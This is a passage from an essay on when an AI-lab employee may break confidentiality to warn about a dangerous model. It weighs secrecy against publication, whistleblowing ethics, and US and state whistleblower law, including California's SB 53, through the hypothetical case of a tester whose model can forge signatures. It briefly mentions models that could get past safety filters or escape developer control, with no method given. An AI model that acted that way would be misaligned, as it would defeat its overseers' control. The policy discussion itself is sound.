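| The idea of public-key cryptography | James Ellis at GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
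| The RSA cipher | Clifford Cocks at GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974; the NSA earlier | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |
| The weaknesses that AI found in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Methods still unpublished | Unknown |

GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, discovered public-key cryptography before academic researchers did, but kept this secret until 1997. Its staff had not seen how useful the idea would become, and because of the secrecy Britain lost most of the credit and any chance of a patent. The public got the idea at most a few years later than it would have if GCHQ had published.

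Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and studying how the difference spreads. IBM's researchers found it while designing the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted in 1977, and they strengthened the cipher against it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had said nothing because the NSA feared the technique would work against many other ciphers. After Biham and Shamir rediscovered it, they used it to break several ciphers whose designers had not known to defend against it. Secrecy therefore protected the NSA's advantage for 16 years while leaving other people's ciphers exposed.

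The 2026 discoveries look like the fastest rediscovery of the group, but outsiders can't measure the interval because OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the dates. Their joint statement also doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. Even if they did, the two companies were testing similar models on similar problems in the same year, so their discoveries were less independent than those of a British spy agency and a Stanford professor.

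AI know-how can also spread without anyone rediscovering it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how companies could protect the techniques behind AI progress. A company can lock away the large files that hold a model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training, but a technique is often short enough to explain in one conversation. Techniques exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and the report lists 44 ways an adversary could get them. Experts consulted for the report thought methods aimed at people were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Staff also reveal information by accident in conversations and conference talks.

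RAND's researchers think companies can make theft substantially harder with fairly ordinary measures, such as sorting information by sensitivity and limiting who sees it. Protection against the most capable states would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and might be impossible without government help. Judith's method is easier to protect than most because only six people know it. But if a spy steals it, attackers will have the code while device makers still know nothing, which is worse for the public than either successful secrecy or full publication.

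Lists of rediscoveries also exaggerate how quickly secrets come out. Suppose governments hid 100 discoveries thirty years ago, outsiders found ten of them after five years on average, and the other 90 are still secret. A historian could list only the ten, and would conclude that secrecy delays outsiders by about five years. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because some rediscoveries are also kept secret. If Soviet codebreakers found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept quiet, the table's figure of 16 years overstates how long secrecy kept it from the people who mattered most.

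A better method is to start with a set of secrets and count how many of them others find. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, did this for software flaws, using a private collection of more than 200 working attacks. It estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked mainly at browsers and phones, which many people search for bugs, and put the yearly rate at roughly 15% to 20%.

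If a fraction r of secrets comes out each year, the chance that one lasts t years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7%, a secret has a 94% chance of lasting one year and a 75% chance of lasting five. At 20%, the chances are 80% and 33%. So secrecy only delays exposure, but device makers need only one year to replace Judith's signatures, and at either rate the secret would probably last that long. But these rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. The AI models of 2026 search much faster, so the rate for a weakness like hers could be far higher.

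### When nobody can fix the flaw quickly

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made the main objection to publishing AI research openly in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer-security researchers had learned from experience that publishing flaws usually helps defenders, and many AI researchers had adopted the same view. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the lesson might not apply to AI, because it depended on features of software. Publication helps attackers more if they can use the information and would not otherwise have found it. It helps defenders more if they have the resources to look for a solution, a good one exists, and it can easily reach everyone. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines overnight, but society has no equivalent for, say, convincing fake text.

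The weakness Judith found falls between these cases. A fix exists, but it would take about a year to reach everyone's devices. Anyone with $40,000 to spend could use her code during that year. No attacker is known to have the code now.

Evidence from ordinary software supports both sides. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that, at any given moment, a company was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch once a flaw was public. But in *Before We Knew It* (2012), which examined flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found that attacks increased after disclosure by a factor of up to 100,000, though they had already gone on in secret for an average of 312 days.

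Supporters of publication reply that attackers may already have the method, in which case secrecy only keeps defenders ignorant. One example is MD5, a function that many digital signatures once relied on. Chinese researchers showed in 2004 that it was broken, and in 2008 another team used an improved attack to create a fake authority that web browsers would trust. Most companies moved away from MD5, but Microsoft still relied on it in one neglected service. In 2012 security firms discovered Flame, spyware that had used an MD5 forgery to pose as a genuine Windows update. The cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed it and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. They evidently had expert codebreakers, so holding back the academic papers might not have stopped them, and would have given everyone else less reason to abandon MD5.

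This is a good argument for publishing a weakness that well-funded spies can find for themselves. It is less persuasive about criminals, who seldom employ expert mathematicians but can run code that someone else has posted. Defenders also had several years after the first MD5 results before anyone showed how to forge something as valuable as a trusted certificate, whereas Judith's code would already work when it was published.

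Her managers' plans weaken the case for waiting. If they release the model and its filter fails, hiding the code will have gained ten weeks instead of a year. Device makers would then need to start replacing their signatures immediately. They need to believe the danger is real before they start, but giving everyone a working forgery tool would be a very harmful way to convince them. Once they had finished, she could publish the code with much less risk, and other cryptographers could learn from it which designs to avoid. She would still need her employer's permission, or have to be willing to break her agreement for a result that was by then mainly of scientific interest.

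## The view that secrecy may be broken only to give warning

Under the third view, if the approved channels failed, Judith could break her confidentiality agreement to disclose her single page, but not her code. Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing hold a similar view. They agree that a promise of secrecy has some moral weight and that a serious enough danger can outweigh it. They disagree about why, and the answer affects when Judith may speak and whether she has to.

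The philosopher Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that the weight of a promise depends partly on what was promised. For example, a gangster in *The Sopranos* who promises to keep quiet about a murder has no duty to do so. A stricter theory holds that a duty of secrecy is "exclusionary", meaning that whoever owes it shouldn't weigh other reasons at all. That is sensible for routine secrets, since no company could function if its staff reconsidered their promises over every memo. Delmas rejects it as an absolute rule because people have done great harm by following their official roles without question. Even a justified breach may leave the speaker owing the other party something, such as an apology, which Novakovic (2023) calls "moral residue" in *Corporate whistleblowing*.

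### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George thought an engineer was permitted to go public about a dangerous product if three conditions held:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
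2. She has told her superiors about her concern.
3. If they did not act, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

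The extra conditions exist because whistleblowers often suffer for speaking out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains, people do not have to make huge personal sacrifices for others, so nobody has to ruin her career for a warning that will probably fail.

But De George requires documented evidence only for a duty to disclose, not for permission. His test would permit an employee with only a strong hunch to alarm millions of phone owners once the board had turned her away. Novakovic's version makes that evidence a condition of permission. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* likewise rules out disclosure without adequate evidence. This stricter rule is better for AI, because outsiders can rarely examine an unreleased model for themselves.

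### Complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's theory doesn't fit the people we most admire as whistleblowers. His example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 Boisjoly argued against launching the shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. His managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He then told a presidential commission what had happened, which badly damaged his career. His testimony could not save the crew, so Davis concludes that preventing harm can't be the whole reason for speaking. Defenders of De George reply that his conditions were never meant to define whistleblowing, and that a false official record of the accident would itself have done harm.

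Davis bases the duty on complicity, the employee's own part in the wrong. He thinks she must reveal what she knows if she learned it through voluntary work for the organisation, believes the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and believes her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She can tell the public or someone suited to act on its behalf. She doesn't have to expect to succeed or try every internal channel, although her public silence would not make her complicit if a complaint to the board would stop the wrong.

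The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory covers only current insiders, a consequence many people find odd. Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after it fired him, would not count as a whistleblower.

### Secrets of state

Delmas's own theory is about classified information, so it would apply to Judith only if the government classified her finding. She argues that citizens of a democracy have a duty to respect the way it allocates power, including the power to decide what stays secret. Someone who leaks classified information to challenge how officials use their power breaches that duty. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism", and distinguishes it from spying, which aims to damage the state. She thinks it can be justified under three conditions:

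- Officials are hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker has tried lawful routes, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- She takes serious care to limit the harm, by choosing the recipients carefully and editing what she gives them.

Delmas thinks Snowden met all three. He did not complain internally, but an earlier NSA whistleblower, Thomas Drake, had done so and later faced charges under the Espionage Act. Snowden also gave his documents to journalists who edited them. Delmas is more critical of Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks about 750,000 documents, including unedited diplomatic cables that prosecutors said identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. She thinks this detracts from the justification for Manning's leak but does not necessarily undermine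 it.

Delmas's theory suits AI in one respect, because the hidden policy doesn't have to be illegal. If the NSA classified Judith's finding and kept the weakness for its own spying while everyone's phones stayed exposed, that might be lawful, but voters would have good reason to want a say in it. Delmas is too optimistic, though, when she writes that the risks of misguided leaks are "next to null" if the leaker tries lawful routes and limits the harm. Even a page as carefully edited as Judith's would be an idea hazard.

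### What professional and international texts advise

In its code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), the largest professional body in computing, expects members to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and research data, unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, organisational rules or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". Members must also report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm, and if leaders do nothing, blowing the whistle "may be necessary". The code warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Members should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it.

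Judith's case fits the exception to confidentiality unusually well, because her managers are breaking the company's own published policy. The ACM code would support her telling the government's cybersecurity agency, but it gives less support for telling device makers and very little for telling a journalist. ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* is a little broader. Under it, engineers should disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities", which might well include the head of security at a phone company. Neither code would protect Judith from a lawsuit.

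These codes give more weight to danger than to other kinds of wrongdoing. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers once considered the case of an engineer who objected to wasteful defence spending. Because public safety was not at stake, the board left it to his conscience whether to go public.

The Tshwane Principles deal with government secrets. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres issued them in 2013 after meeting with experts from more than 70 countries. The principles would protect officials and government contractors who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or public danger, including threats to public health and safety. The person must normally have raised the matter with an internal or independent body first, but can skip this step if there is a serious and imminent danger to life or health. They may reveal only as much as is reasonably necessary,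 and must reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

Someone outside these protections could still raise a public-interest defence in court. The judges would ask whether disclosure served the public better than secrecy would have, considering how much she revealed, what damage it risked, whether she had tried other channels and how urgent the matter was. Delmas also wants the courts to allow a defence based on the public's right to know. The American espionage laws contain no such defence, and the Tshwane Principles have no legal force. Even if a country adopted one, a researcher would learn whether it covered her only after she had spoken and prosecutors had charged her.

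### Why AI is a hard case

De George had cars in mind, and Ford's engineers could crash a Pinto to see whether it burned. The dangers of AI are often harder to demonstrate. Judith can show that the model forges signatures, but not that criminals will get past the filter. A colleague who fears that a future model will escape human control has even less evidence, because nothing like it has happened on a large scale. Creating many of these dangers is also legal. That is a problem under the many whistleblower statutes that require a suspected violation of law, but not for De George or Davis, who ask only about harm or moral wrong.

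The view is harder to apply when the harm is uncertain. De George's original wording covers harm that the product "will" do, while a later version, summarised in *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, requires a "substantial threat" of serious harm. If a release has a 5% chance of compromising a million phones, the expected number compromised is 50,000, but probably none will be. Counting only near-certain harm would prevent anyone from warning about a new danger in time, but counting a tiny chance of an enormous disaster would let an imaginative employee justify almost any leak.

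Rahul Sagar, who defends secrecy agreements, argues that leakers can't foresee the consequences of what they reveal. Kumar and Santoro answer that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, so a rule that demanded full knowledge would forbid all disclosure. They would ask instead for truthful information and good evidence. For AI, it would help to ask also that a warning include its weak points. Judith's page, for example, should state that she has not tested the filter.

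Trying every internal route first can also use up the time in which a warning would help. Judith's company plans to release the model in ten weeks, and device makers need about 52 weeks to change their signatures. If she warned them today and they started at once, they would still be exposed for about 42 weeks after the release, assuming that the filter failed immediately. A two-week appeal to the board would raise that to 44 weeks. The appeal would still be worthwhile if the chance of the board postponing the release until the switch was complete were above about 4.5% (2/44). If the board took six weeks to answer, the chance would have to be above 12.5% (6/48).

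So Judith should probably go to the board, but with a deadline. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* loosens De George's third condition by allowing an engineer to stop working through internal procedures once continuing would put the public, or herself, at unreasonable risk.

### Judith's case under the two tests

On De George's test, Judith can't go public yet. The harm would be serious if the filter failed, and her managers know about the finding, although she should make sure they also have her objection in writing. But she hasn't gone to the board. If the board turned her down, she would be permitted to publish her single page.

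She would still have no duty to publish it. Her three tests and her colleague's check would convince an impartial observer that the attack works, but not that the company's plan is wrong, since the filter might work. She could address this by testing the filter before the release. The requirement that going public prevent the harm is harder to meet. A warning would give device makers at most a ten-week head start on a year's work, which would reduce the harm but not prevent it.

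Under Davis's test, by contrast, Judith would have a duty to speak if the board refused to act, even if she expected device makers to ignore her. She learned of the weakness through work she chose to do. Her managers are about to release a dangerous model after promising the public that they would report such findings to the government first. Breaking that promise is wrong whether or not the filter holds, and probably seriously wrong, since the promise was meant to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Judith's testing also contributes to the wrong, because it lets the company present the model as properly examined.

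| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Judith has not gone to the board, but has good reason to think it would back her managers | Not yet permitted | Duty to speak |
| The board has refused to act | Permitted, no duty | Duty to speak |
| Judith resigns after the refusal, before the release | Permitted, no duty | Probably no duty |
| A recruiter at the company finds the page on a printer, and the board refuses to listen to her | Permitted, no duty | Probably no duty |

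The case of Judith's resignation counts against Davis's theory, because phone owners would be in just as much danger the day after she left, and she would still be one of the few people who could warn them. The theory explains why Judith has more responsibility than the recruiter. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular warning is wise, because a page that only cleared Judith's conscience could still prompt attackers to start looking.

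De George wrote his conditions for public disclosures. It would make little sense to apply them as strictly to a confidential report to the government's cybersecurity agency, which can keep the page from attackers and ask device makers to prepare. If the board refused, Judith would do best to go to the agency first.

### If the proof gives away the method

On the facts so far, Judith could prove her claim without revealing the code. An outside expert could choose a test key, and she could send back a signature forged for it. But if each forgery contained a pattern from which a good cryptographer could work out how the model made it, anything that proved her claim would also reveal the method.

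De George's three conditions for permission would not change. Once the board had refused, they would let her post the forgery online, because none of them depends on what harm the disclosure itself would do. This is a serious gap, and it is there because the test was designed for cars, where telling people that a fuel tank may explode doesn't help anyone blow one up. His test would at least impose no duty to publish, because publishing the proof would help to cause the harm.

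Davis's theory would still require Judith to reveal the wrong. But posting the forgery would make her contribute to the attacks, and a theory about avoiding complicity can hardly require that. She could do her duty by showing the proof privately to someone who can act for the public, such as the government's cryptographers. Delmas's requirement to limit harm leads to the same answer.

Kumar and Santoro ask that a disclosure be as informative as possible "for a given audience", which suggests giving different people different amounts of information. A few trusted experts could see the forgery, and the public could get the conclusion with the experts' names attached. But if no trustworthy expert would look at it, Judith could only state her claim without proof, and device makers would have little reason to believe her. The third view would still forbid her to publish the proof, and people who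 favour full publication would call this its worst failure.

### Too demanding or too permissive

A common objection is that the conditions are too burdensome for the person who gives the warning. Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its regulator to deal with bad financial advice to elderly and vulnerable customers, and went to the press in 2013. Novakovic reports that the bank fired him, his family left him under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. De George's second and third conditions also require a whistleblower to identify herself to everyone who could fire her before she may speak to anyone outside the organization.

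Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether such risks put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that people who know of abuses by intelligence agencies do have a duty to expose them, and deserve blame if they stay silent. Davis's theory offers a reason to expect more of insiders, because we ask more of someone who is helping to cause a harm than of a bystander. Anonymity would reduce the risks, and Delmas accepts it where open disclosure is too dangerous, as do Kumar and Santoro. It would give Judith little protection, because her team has only six people.

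Sagar and other defenders of secrecy make the opposite complaint, that these conditions let anyone who is sincere break a promise. The person who wants to speak decides whether the harm is serious and whether her evidence is good enough. Mistakes also become more likely when many people can each decide alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Kumar and Santoro propose a "harm test", under which a disclosure is justified at first sight if the whistleblower expects to lose more from it than she gains. They admit that this test isn't enough on its own. It would screen out someone who leaks for money, but not a fanatic willing to lose everything.

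A better safeguard is to have someone else check the evidence. Judith could ask a lawyer which independent expert might lawfully see her page, and ask that expert to look for mistakes. Limiting what she discloses also reduces the damage if she is wrong. An unnecessary warning could cost device makers a great deal of money and unfairly hurt her employer, although the device makers would end up with safer signatures.

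Companies could also remove much of the conflict in advance. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish theories that treat whistleblowing as a last resort from those that treat it as an ordinary duty of people who work in an organisation. If Judith's contract had required her to report findings like this one to a named government office, she could have done so as part of her job, without breaking a promise. Her company's safety policy came close, but left the reporting to her managers.

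## Which warnings whistleblower law protects

Judith's contract gives her no right to report a danger to the government, but a statute may. The United States has dozens of separate whistleblower laws and no general one. Whether any of them helps her depends on who employs her, what she reports, whom she tells and what a court can do for her afterwards. Most forbid an employer to punish her for a report. They don't protect her from prosecution if she gives classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it.

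### American government secrets

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety. They can take unclassified information to anyone, including a newspaper, if no statute specifically prohibits its release. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe, and the Interior Department fired her. She won her job back in 2011, after a federal appeals court held that the seriousness of such a danger depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and what kind it is.

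By law, classified information may go only to people trusted to keep it secret. An employee can take it to her agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. Since 2019 the Act has also protected some classified disclosures to Congress, but not those that reveal intelligence sources and methods. Inspectors general and congressional committees have cleared staff and can demand more documents, so they can act on a report of a weakness without publishing it, whereas a newspaper story would also reveal the weakness to foreign spies.

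The Act excludes the NSA and other intelligence agencies. A separate law protects their staff if they report to an inspector general, the head of their agency or the congressional intelligence committees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how an "urgent concern" reaches Congress:

1. The employee gives her complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
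2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general rejects it, she may contact the committees herself, but she must first notify the head of the agency and follow directions on how to do so securely.

This process can fail at the second step. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it only after a public dispute. An urgent concern also has to be something like a flagrant abuse or a violation of law. Differences of opinion about policy don't count, so an NSA analyst who thought the agency should warn phone makers about a weakness instead of exploiting it might have no urgent concern to report.

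The Supreme Court considered secrets that are sensitive but not classified in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, about a possible plot to hijack airliners. It then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel bills. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office, and when neither complaint worked, he told a reporter. After members of Congress protested, the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. In 2006 it learned that MacLean was the source and fired him, because its regulations forbade disclosing "sensitive security information".

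The Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the government argued that the regulations were law. Seven of the nine justices held that only a statute counts, partly because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision. If a regulation were enough, any agency could escape the Act by writing one. The statute behind the TSA's rules did not itself prohibit anything, since it only told the agency to make rules. The two dissenters thought it did require the TSA to keep such information secret. The majority added that the president could still prohibit such disclosures by executive order.

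*MacLean* could matter at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff are civilian employees. If the office created a label such as "sensitive AI information", a tester who told a newspaper about a serious danger could argue that the label was not a statute. But the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's secrets without authority, might count as a statute that bars the disclosure. And if officials had properly classified her results, *MacLean* would not help her.

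Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of secrecy agreements. Virginia Democrats responded that September with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking such an agreement.

Contractors' employees, who would include Judith if her company took on NSA work, have weaker rights. Two statutes protect them if they report a substantial and specific danger, or misconduct connected with a federal contract, to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials and managers. They can sue if they have not received relief after 210 days. But neither statute protects disclosures to the press, and both exclude work for intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress gave contractors at those agencies some protection,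 but the executive branch enforces it and the contractors have no right to sue. A Senate bill to expand contractors' protections appeared on the House's schedule for November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America.

### The missing public-interest defence

Under the espionage laws, prosecutors must prove that a leaker acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that she knew she was breaking the law, not that she meant any harm. Her reasons are therefore largely irrelevant to guilt, and judges often stop juries from hearing them. When Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at his 1973 trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. Samuel Morison, a navy analyst who sent a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard, argued that Congress had meant the law for spies, but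 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988.

The best argument against a public-interest defence is that prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets to rebut it. If Judith claimed that her disclosure had protected millions of phones, the government might need to show which operations she had ruined. Closed hearings would reduce this problem. Canada allows a limited defence for people permanently bound to secrecy, but they must normally have raised their concerns with their own department and then with an independent review body before disclosing anything. A similar American rule would at least let a jury hear why Judith spoke.

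Britain has no such defence either. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, staff of intelligence agencies such as GCHQ commit a crime if they disclose anything about their intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors usually have to prove damage. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for each American count.

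Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act 1989 after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The judge had told the jury that the public interest was whatever the government of the day decided it was. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords confirmed that the Act had no public-interest defence, reasoning that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could have taken his concerns to designated officials, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner for complaints, but the National Security Act 2023 included neither. Britain's employment law doesn't protect these disclosures either, because it excludes any disclosure that is a crime.

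### California's SB 53

For company secrets, the most specific American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI counted as large. Others have probably qualified since, but companies often keep their computing totals secret, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her employer.

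A "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report certain dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees may report only violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include most security staff, or narrowly enough to cover only part of a safety team. Judith would probably qualify because she tests models, but contractors and outside evaluators would not.

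The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property damage of $900 million would not qualify even if it were certain. A 2% chance of $2 billion in damage might qualify if a court considered 2% "material", although the expected loss is only $40 million.

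The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that this excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. Judith is worried that criminals will direct the model to forge updates, so her finding would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

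Judith has a better argument under another part of the law, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially misleading statements about its compliance. If her company's framework includes its promise to report findings like hers, breaking that promise would violate California law, and any employee could report the violation. She knows of no statute that requires a report to the government, but this one may make her company's promise binding. The company could reply that the promise is in a different document, or that it can't have broken the promise before releasing the model.

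A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority". The term would surely include the government's cybersecurity agency, but LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't protect an employee who tells phone makers, outside evaluators or journalists, even in an emergency. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public-records law, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on.

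The company cannot use a contract to block a protected report. If it fires the employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her considerably, because her managers know their reasons much better than she does. A court can also order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

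The government's penalty is much weaker. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. A company that breaks the law's other safety duties can be fined up to $1 million.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The release is ten weeks away, so a quarterly report of Judith's complaint could reach the board too late.

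SB 53 has two federal exceptions that matter for codebreaking. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If Judith's company signed an NSA contract limiting whom its staff could tell, that contract might override her right to go to California's attorney general.

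It is too early to know how well the law works. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has created a danger without breaking a law, so even a well-founded report may achieve little.

### New York and other states

New York, Illinois and California have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. An early draft protected staff, but the final Act appears to leave them to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law.

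That older law is wider than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law, and LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough. The report must go to a supervisor or a public body, and an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. Judith would therefore have a stronger claim about the danger itself in New York than under California's AI-specific law, at least if forged updates could disable something like a hospital device. Illinois widened its general law in 2025 to cover similar dangers.

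Employees in most other states have less protection. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 states that protect workers from dismissal for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required workers to identify a specific statute their employer violated.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people across the country who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and there is a companion bill in the House. The protection would cover reports to an employer, a regulator or Congress, but not to the press. The House text on congress.wiki would forbid employers to punish independent contractors as well as employees,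 and would cover retaliation after the job has ended, such as blacklisting.

Under the bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The right to go to court matters because the department can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower whose retaliation complaint took nearly four years to investigate. The bill would also ban contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

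LawAI judged that the bill met almost all of its own criteria for a good whistleblower law. AIWI also supports the bill but warns that it could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap could leave Judith without the bill's protection, because her best claim is that her company broke a California law. AIWI's detailed analysis, by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), also proposes changes to the bill's penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

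In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The larger AI safety bills have focused less on protecting staff. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, had a whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from that summer, called this the draft's best-thought-out provision and criticized the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, for containing "not one word of it". That bill would have set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents without protecting the employees who used it.

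By December three major proposals were before Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no whistleblower clause in any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, doesn't mention one either. The full texts may still contain one.

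| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025, not law | Yes, including for dangers that break no law |
| Defence bill amendment | Offered June 2026, not known to have passed | Nearly the same |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not law | None in the July text |
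| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, not law | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None announced |

Another bill might help Judith indirectly. In October 2026, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced a bill that would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies the Federal Trade Commission oversees. The commission polices deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a published safety promise. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

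### The European Union

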